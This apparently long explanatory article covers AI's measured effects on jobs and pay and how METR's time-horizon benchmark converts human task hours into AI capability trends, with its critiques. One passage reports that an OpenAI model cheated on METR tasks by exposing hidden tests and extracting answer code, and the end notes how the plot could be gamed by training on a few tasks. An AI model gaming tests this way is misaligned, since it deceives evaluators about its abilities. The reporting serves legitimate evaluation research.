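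The time saved can also go to new work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also summarises the framework of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation takes tasks away from workers, but higher productivity raises the demand for labour elsewhere, and new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. The net effect on employment can be positive or negative.

So far, most people seem to fill the time they save with other work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2024. Among users of AI chatbots, 85% said they spent saved time on other tasks, and about 30% said they used it to do more of the same task. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other work existed only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots,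 about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks. About 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and many teachers said they had to detect AI-written homework. An employer who counts the hours saved on drafting but not the hours added for reviewing will overestimate the gain.

### Effects on pay and employment so far

Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records of monthly pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and similar people who didn't use chatbots. The differences centred on zero, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large gains.

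An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated the average time saving at 3%. If all of that had gone into higher pay or shorter recorded hours for users, the effect should have been visible. But payroll records can miss smaller adjustments. A salaried accountant who now finishes work at four and reads the news until five has the same recorded hours as before.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of early-career workers in US occupations exposed to AI had declined sharply since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut young workers' jobs more than others had. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors. It doesn't rule out an effect on all firms alike, such as customers using AI to do what they used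 to pay an agency for. The Danish records also end before AI agents came into wide use.

Evidence from 2026 is broader but less precise. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. Few saw much effect on employment or productivity. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that US executives were more positive, but perceived larger gains than researchers could measure. These gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs, which would help explain why employment has held up in most firms. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) concluded in July that data on output and jobs showed limited signs of a broad transformation.

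The information sector, which includes software publishing, may be an exception. Its labour productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, and so is the sector, since programmers report some of the largest time savings. But output per hour rises by about the same amount whether a company sells 10% more software with the same hours of work or the same amount of software with 9% fewer hours, so productivity alone doesn't show what happened to jobs.

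## How AI tests use human hours to measure difficulty

Surveys and payroll records show what people have done with AI, but they come out months after a new model. Researchers can find out sooner what a model can do by testing it. If they measure each test task by how long it takes a person, they can report that the model can do two-hour tasks rather than that it scored 61%.

### The trouble with test scores

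Most AI tests, or benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Once models get nearly everything right, researchers call the test saturated. If last year's model scored 96% and this year's scores 98%, the new one may be slightly better or far better, because the test has nothing hard enough to show the difference. Researchers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, on which the same model may score 20%, and nobody can say how that compares with 98% on the old test.

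Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, write that benchmark writers often choose questions because current models fail them, which biases comparisons with people. They wanted a scale that could measure both GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, and the models of 2025. Human time can be that scale because researchers can time people on both a quiz question and a software project. When models master the existing tasks, researchers can add longer ones and keep the same unit.

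A scale in minutes is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the paper, gives a reason to expect this. AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task step by step) often have the skill for each step but struggle to carry out many in a row. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 50 steps right in a row. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide. In the paper's data, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate.

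### From Ngo's proposal to METR's paper

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed using human time to measure what AI systems can do. He described a "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month of working time, about 167 hours, for a task. He thought such a system would have to be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had discussed similar ideas in 2020.

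METR, the nonprofit where most of the paper's authors worked, made the idea measurable by narrowing it. Ngo had in mind intellectual work in general, but METR tested only software and research tasks. Ngo also gave people a fixed amount of time and asked whether AI would do better, while METR mostly fixes what counts as success and records how long people take to achieve it. A computer can then check whether an AI system has succeeded, so nobody has to judge whose work is better.

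The paper calls its measure the time horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines it so that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

### Timing the humans

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, mostly in software, that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a programmer's work that take up to 30 seconds, because they needed them to measure models from before 2023.

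| Task | Baseline time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to a new format, using examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

To get these baseline times, METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Because they have never seen the project before, METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who has worked on the code for years.

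METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and 13.5 hours, it multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, which gives three hours. The ordinary average would be 5.5 hours, mostly because of the slowest person.

Only successful human attempts count towards a task's length. The paper used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, but only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. People who give up might have needed longer than those who finish, so leaving them out can make a hard task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

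METR's researchers estimated the baseline times for 21 HCAST tasks instead of timing people. RE-Bench works more like Ngo's proposal, with a fixed time of eight hours for every task. To succeed, an AI agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Turning successes into a time horizon

Each AI agent attempts every task several times, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts per task, and METR now uses six. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, even when the task is scored on a continuous scale. It also gives less weight to similar tasks, so nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks.

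METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = slope × log₂(time horizon ÷ baseline time)

A computer finds the time horizon and the slope that best match the successes and failures. The logarithm has base 2, so the slope is how much z falls each time the task doubles in length. For a task exactly as long as the time horizon, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula gives a probability of 50%.

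The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A probability of 80% means four successes for each failure, so e^z = 4 and z = 1.386. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 1.386 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two hours.

| Baseline time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
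| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

With a slope of 1, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours. So two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

A company that wants to hand work over to AI will usually care about success rates well above 50%. A 99% horizon would be more useful, but METR doesn't report one. In the example it would be three minutes, and measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few tasks with faulty scoring could also ruin the result, since a model that never failed would score only 99% if 1% of the tasks were broken.

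### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a ten-hour time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent gets the same credit for a ten-hour task whether it finishes in 40 minutes or takes all night, and a one-hour task still counts as one hour if the agent spends three days on it.

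Several short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. Likewise, the office worker's sixty invoices are a ten-minute task done sixty times. A long task in METR's sense is one where later work depends on earlier work. Debugging a complicated system is an example, since each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers what they have already tried.

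The 50% could mean that a model always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half, or that it has an even chance at each. METR found a mixture of the two. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original version of the test. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who needs a task done every week would want to know which group it belongs to, because trying again helps only with the mixed group.

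The number also applies only to the kinds of tasks in the test, which are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons for other economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Faster doubling

GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the 2025 paper's later version, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so the horizon doubled nearly twelve times in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to all the leading models and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

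In January 2026, METR published a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks. It had also removed 15 and changed 53, often because they were confusing or had scoring errors. On the new test, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's summary of the results, which gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

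| Publication | Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 revision | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent leading models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first two rows exaggerate how much progress sped up during 2025. For the whole period since 2019, METR got a doubling time of 196 days with both the old and the new tasks (the earliest models kept their old results). Counting only models since 2023, it got 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. About half of the 65-day drop from 196 to 131 therefore comes from leaving out the early years and half from changing the tasks, along with small differences in which models METR included. The first half is a sign of real acceleration, while the second shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.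 METR thinks the added tasks probably follow a slightly different trend.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for individual models, raising GPT-5's by 55% and lowering that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR's measurements changed again in March 2026, when it corrected a separate error in its curve fitting.

The doubling time is nevertheless more reliable than any single time horizon. If every baseline time were twice as long as it should be, all the horizons would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that an error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious, because it would distort only the results of new models.

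### Running out of long tasks

METR has the least data on long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The January revision increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks, the best models could do nearly everything in the new version too. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

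Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Suppose METR wants three successful times for a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts fail, as on HCAST and RE-Bench. It would need about six attempts, or 240 hours of skilled work if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. At $100 an hour, that is $24,000 for one task. Thirty such tasks would take 7,200 hours, nearly three times the human work behind the whole 2025 paper.

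When a test has few long tasks, a small change in results can greatly change a time horizon. Suppose a test has ten tasks of about 16 hours and nothing longer, and the curve has a slope of 0.6. If a model succeeds at seven of the ten, the curve reaches 50% at about 43 hours. If it succeeds at nine, that rises to about 203 hours. Two more successes multiply the time horizon by almost five, and both figures are far longer than any task in the test.

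This is why the confidence intervals became so wide. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from about 3 to 12 hours. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because the baseline times for so many of the longest tasks are guesses.

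GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, caused a different problem by cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests and, in another task, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

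| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks METR most needed.

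METR's usual rule makes sense for testing whether a model does what users ask, because a programmer who steals the answer hasn't done the job. As a measure of ability it is probably too strict, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting the attempts as successes assumes it would have solved all of them, which is much less plausible. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

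So for the strongest model it tested that June, METR relied more on other evidence than on its time-horizon measurement. METR's staff already had to check by hand the attempts that automatic searches flagged as suspicious. These checks matter more as models get better at finding flaws in a test.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

In its November 2026 update to the test, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended and call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

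The longer tasks make it possible to report a time horizon of a 40-hour work week, well beyond the 16 hours that the previous version could measure. But estimated times can be wrong by more than measured ones, and an analyst who estimates that a task takes about a week may never learn that most people would need two. If the longest tasks really took twice as long as estimated, a model with a reported time horizon of one week would have a true horizon closer to two weeks. If they took half as long, its true horizon would be closer to two and a half days. The update's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

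In one judgement task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The staff considered none of the designs useful, but the models are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR would find useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

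Tasks like these don't fit easily into the formula. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs 30 times faster, but an expert has to read each proposed evaluation, and two experts may disagree about it. Every attempt has to be scored as a success or a failure to calculate a time horizon, so six attempts at each of a hundred open-ended tasks would mean 600 expert reviews for every new model. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

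The trend in time horizons therefore mainly covers work that a computer can check. Developers can also train models most easily on this work, because a program can reward correct answers automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the broader test but said that researchers need to do much more.

### Asking experts, or working backwards from AI results

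OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers a much wider range of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and property managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work and reported how long each one takes. The average task takes about seven hours, and some take weeks. Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

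Asking an expert how long a task takes costs far less than hiring six people to attempt it. It also gives the time for someone who knows the job, whereas METR's contractors start with no background. But even experts can report inaccurate times, as Medicare's surveys of surgeons show. GDPval's experts have less reason to exaggerate than the surgeons, because no fee depends on their answers.

An error in these times also matters less, because GDPval doesn't use them to calculate its main result, the share of tasks on which experts rate the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. A model that matches professionals on half of the tasks does not therefore have a seven-hour time horizon, because it might do equally well on one-hour and 20-hour tasks. The curve would then be flat, and a time horizon would have no meaning. The reported hours are useful for other questions, such as what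 the work would cost at a professional's wage.

*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to measure difficulty in human hours without timing people on new tasks. It points out that METR's method needs a separate human study for each benchmark, and that such studies can't keep up with the number of new benchmarks. It instead estimates a task's difficulty based on which AI models succeed at it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert that difficulty into hours.

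In a simplified example, a task that average models solve half the time has a difficulty of 0 and takes a person one hour. Among tasks with known times, human hours quadruple with each additional point of difficulty. For a new task with a difficulty of 1.5, the method predicts 4 to the power of 1.5, or eight, human hours, although no person has attempted it.

This could be an easy way to compare old benchmarks that have AI results but no human times. Its accuracy depends on how closely difficulty for AI tracks the time humans need, which varies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If an AI system finds a new task about as hard as those, the method can't show whether a person would need 2 minutes or 30.

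Times inferred in this way also can't serve as evidence that longer tasks are harder for AI, because the method assumes they are. If models learned to do a kind of work that takes people a week, a new calculation from their results could classify that work as short. Someone would have to time a few people doing the work to find the mistake.

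## Why tasks of equal length are not equally hard for AI

Describing an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do works best if all tasks that take people ten hours are about equally hard for it, as they would be under one simple model of how AI agents fail.

### A constant chance of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might run the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate would then fall with length the way a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% time horizon h would be the half-life. For a task that takes a person the time T:

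probability of success = 0.5^(T/h)

An agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed at half of all ten-hour tasks. A 20-hour task is like two ten-hour tasks in a row, so the agent would succeed at a quarter of those. Its 80% horizon is the task length T at which 0.5^(T/h) = 0.8, where h is the ten-hour horizon. This gives T = 0.32h, or 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon would be about nine minutes.

METR's data don't fit this well. The 80% horizons in its 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant risk would make them only about three times shorter. Hamilton (2026) reran the data with the Weibull distribution, which can describe a risk that changes over time. It adds one number, κ (kappa):

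probability of success = 0.5^((T/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. If κ is above 1, the risk of failure grows as the work goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. Hamilton found that the risk falls instead, so κ is below 1. Ord accepted that this was probably right.

The table compares three curves for an agent with a ten-hour horizon, using a κ of 0.7 and a slope of 0.6 as examples.

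| Human time | Constant risk | Falling risk | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |

The last two curves meet at two hours, but on three-minute tasks one predicts 17 failures per thousand attempts and the other predicts 10. Such differences are very hard to measure. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, estimated in a note for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. METR's whole test had 228 tasks at the time.

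An agent's hourly risk of failure may appear to fall as tasks get longer only because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours in one kind of work and 50 hours in another, and a test contains equal numbers of both. It succeeds on 45% of ten-hour tasks and 38% of 20-hour tasks. If the risk were constant across the whole test, a 45% success rate at ten hours would imply 20% at 20 hours. The risk is constant within each kind of work, but almost all the successes on long tasks come from the kind the agent is good at.

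GPT-5's results suggest that such differences are large. If its risk of failure were constant, it would have had a roughly even chance of completing every task near its horizon. In six attempts at each task, it would then have succeeded every time or failed every time on about one task in 20, but in METR's tests it did so on two in three.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Kwa also warns against reading much into the 80% horizons. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a model improves on very long tasks, the whole curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can get shorter.

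### How long the tasks really take people

To test how much it matters that METR's contractors are new to each project, Kwa and colleagues used a few problems from METR's own code. The engineers who maintain the code solved them 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. The AI agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. So if an agent can do a task that takes a contractor ten hours, the same task may take a member of staff only half an hour to two hours.

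Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people were still writing emails when most take less than an hour and the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Part of the answer is that some emails depend on context an AI system may lack. An employee can answer a difficult customer in five minutes because she has dealt with him for years. A newcomer might need an hour to read the old correspondence first, and an AI system without access to it would have to guess. The gap between newcomers and staff may be smaller for long tasks, since a newcomer who spends a week on a project learns much of what she lacked on the first day.

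Timing errors affect the horizons in both directions. Leaving out people who gave up makes tasks look too short, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed. Random errors make the horizons of the best models look too long. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times rank that high only because a contractor was slow that day, so a model that solves one gets credit for a longer task than it has done. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for random errors could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%.

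| Change to the human times | A ten-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|
| Take failed attempts into account | 12.8 to 14.7 hours |
| Correct for random errors | about 7 hours (range 4 to 10) |
| Systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people | 4.3 or 23 hours |
| Use the times of staff who know the code | 33 minutes to 2 hours |

The first two corrections nearly cancel out. The last row gives the shorter figure, which a company needs if it wants to replace experienced staff. It doesn't correct a mistake, since METR says that it measures newcomers.

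The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the reanalysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could have biased the result. Suppose the best horizon rose from one hour to eight in 18 months, doubling three times, or once every six months. If the engineers who timed the one-hour tasks would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour ones, the horizon really doubled four times, or once every four and a half months.

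People also fail at long tasks, so a model with a 50% success rate may do no worse than they do. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to METR's contractors as well as to the models, and measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the contractors. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison probably favors the models, because Kwa says contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The result is also unstable, because when the two curves are almost parallel, a small improvement in one moves their crossing point a long way.

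### When extra minutes add little difficulty

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the formula's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, the same for all models. When they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest, the curve predicted better than the straight line.

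The curve of difficulty against the logarithm of task length is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Suppose that a two-minute task has a difficulty of 1.0, a 30-minute task 1.3 and a five-hour task 4.0. A model whose ability rises from 1.0 to 1.3 extends its time horizon from 2 minutes to 30, but another gain of 0.3 extends it only to about 39 minutes. As Nguyen and Fithian put it, the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

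Nguyen and Fithian estimate GPT-4's horizon at four minutes, so the models that followed it had to pass through these task lengths, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Part of their apparent progress may therefore have required little improvement in ability. The best models of 2026 are far beyond these lengths. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well over the full range of task lengths.

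How contractors spend their time may explain part of the flat stretch. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 12-minute task could therefore contain less real work (three minutes) than a five-minute task (almost four).

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that hours can measure ability. If ability grew in proportion to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, which more than doubled the horizon, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

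Lewis argues that the exponential growth probably comes from how human completion times are spread. Suppose a test has ten tasks of one minute, ten of ten minutes, ten of 100 minutes and so on. If a model solves ten more tasks every year, its score rises steadily while its time horizon grows tenfold each year. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how fast ability itself is growing.

Tasks of equal length are not equally hard for AI, which is a good reason not to call a model twice as capable because its horizon has doubled. This is less of a problem for employers. They don't need a scale of ability to find out whether AI can now do a day's work that it could not do last year, because human hours describe that directly.

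### Text-based work outside software

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the broadest study of whether length matters in other jobs. The researchers started with the tasks in O\*NET and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%. They collected 12,078 concrete examples of 6,648 tasks, one or two per task, and had five of 41 language models attempt each example.

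People with experience in the job estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. In more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9.

Length made little difference. With human time in minutes, the line they fitted for a rating of 7 or more is:

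log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, so 0 means a 50% success rate. The log-odds are 0.27 lower for a task that is ten times as long, which is a fall of about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate. Because the curve is so flat, a small gain in success rate at every length makes the time horizon much longer. The last column shows the effect of a better model that adds 0.27 to the log-odds at every length.

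| Human time | Success rate | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 69% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 63% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 57% |
| 1,000 hours | 43% | 50% |

A rise of only six or seven percentage points in the success rate at each task length increases the 50% horizon tenfold, from 100 hours to 1,000. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, the same improvement would extend a ten-hour horizon to less than 14 hours. The 1,000-hour figure is extrapolated, since the tasks in the study ranged from less than a minute to a little over a week.

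Because success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, the same ratings can make progress look fast or slow. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. A manager would have noticed only that about three answers in ten needed correcting instead of four. In log-odds, the gain was 0.44. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds by only 0.08, so the gain offsets more than five doublings in 15 months. Mertens and colleagues give a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, but they also calculate that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

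AI's success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, a pattern researchers have called a rising tide. If it fell steeply, progress would be more like a crashing wave, and workers would see AI go from nearly always failing at their tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at all task lengths, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

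How much the success rate falls as tasks get longer also depends on the job. In about half of the job families, it fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. In the others, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of length from zero, so a time horizon has no useful meaning there. The average success rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the models did only the parts that involve text.

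The choice of tasks makes the success rates look high. The study leaves out purely physical work and tasks GPT-4 rated as ones where a language model would be of little help, so 60% is not the share of all work that AI can do. The models also only had to produce text, without having to find the right files, wait for a colleague's answer or keep a program running for a week.

Two features of the method probably make the curve look flatter than it is. The raters estimated the human times, and random errors in such estimates hide part of any real effect of length. If half of the variation in the reported times were error, the true fall would be about 13 points. The raters also judged answers by reading them, and a mistake is easier to miss in a long analysis than in a short note. METR's scoring programs instead check whether the result works.

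These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole difference from software. On the METR curve with a slope of 0.6, success falls from 88% to 50% as tasks lengthen from one hour to ten. A better explanation is that long tasks differ in structure. A person may need ten hours for a report because she has twenty sections to write, and one weak section doesn't ruin the others. In a ten-hour programming task, one early mistake can make everything after it fail.

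If progress continued at the same pace, by 2030 the best models would do 88% to 97% of the study's tasks at the lowest acceptable quality, depending on the length of the task. The projection for work better than an average person's is 78% to 91%. Mertens and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because growth in computing power or improvements in algorithms may slow.

### Screens, coffee and long videos

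METR compared time horizons across domains in July 2025 and found that they grew exponentially outside software too, but from very different levels. According to Kwa's note for METR, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. If that ratio held, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes for this kind of computer use. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

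Some differences between domains arise because certain tasks take people a long time without being difficult. A person may have to watch most of a two-hour film to say what colour car the hero drives. The question is no harder than one about a five-minute clip, so the film's length hardly matters for an AI system that can process the whole film quickly. Similarly, searching ten million words of text for a few facts takes one person weeks but involves no difficult step, and METR doesn't count it as one long task.

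Even within software, a task's length can fail to predict how hard it is for AI. SWE-Lancer, a test published by OpenAI, consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. The price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

### The dispute over METR's graph

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results support no meaningful conclusions and that researchers should look for better evidence. Kwa responds to critics in general in a note that doesn't name Witkin but covers several of the same points.

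Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because a program has to be able to score them, single mistakes rarely ruin them, and they involve no other people or agents. METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" that real work often has, and on the messier half no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa agrees that the tasks are cleaner than real work, and adds that the problem is hard to avoid, since developers can train models on anything a program can grade. The 30% figure is for models up to early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress was slower on the messier tasks.

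His second objection is that models may have memorised answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection, have public solutions. Kwa's note doesn't discuss this. The problems from METR's own code are some evidence against memorisation, because no model could have seen their solutions and the agents still did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. But METR tested agents on only a few of these problems.

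Witkin also criticises the human sample. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional network and collected times from only about three successful attempts per task. Kwa replies that adding random errors to the human times barely changed the results. When *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) raised the small number of tasks, Kwa explained that good tasks are very expensive, so METR had made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. This left few tasks for measuring later models. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that contained GPT-5's horizon, so training on a few of them could have raised a model's measured horizon a lot.

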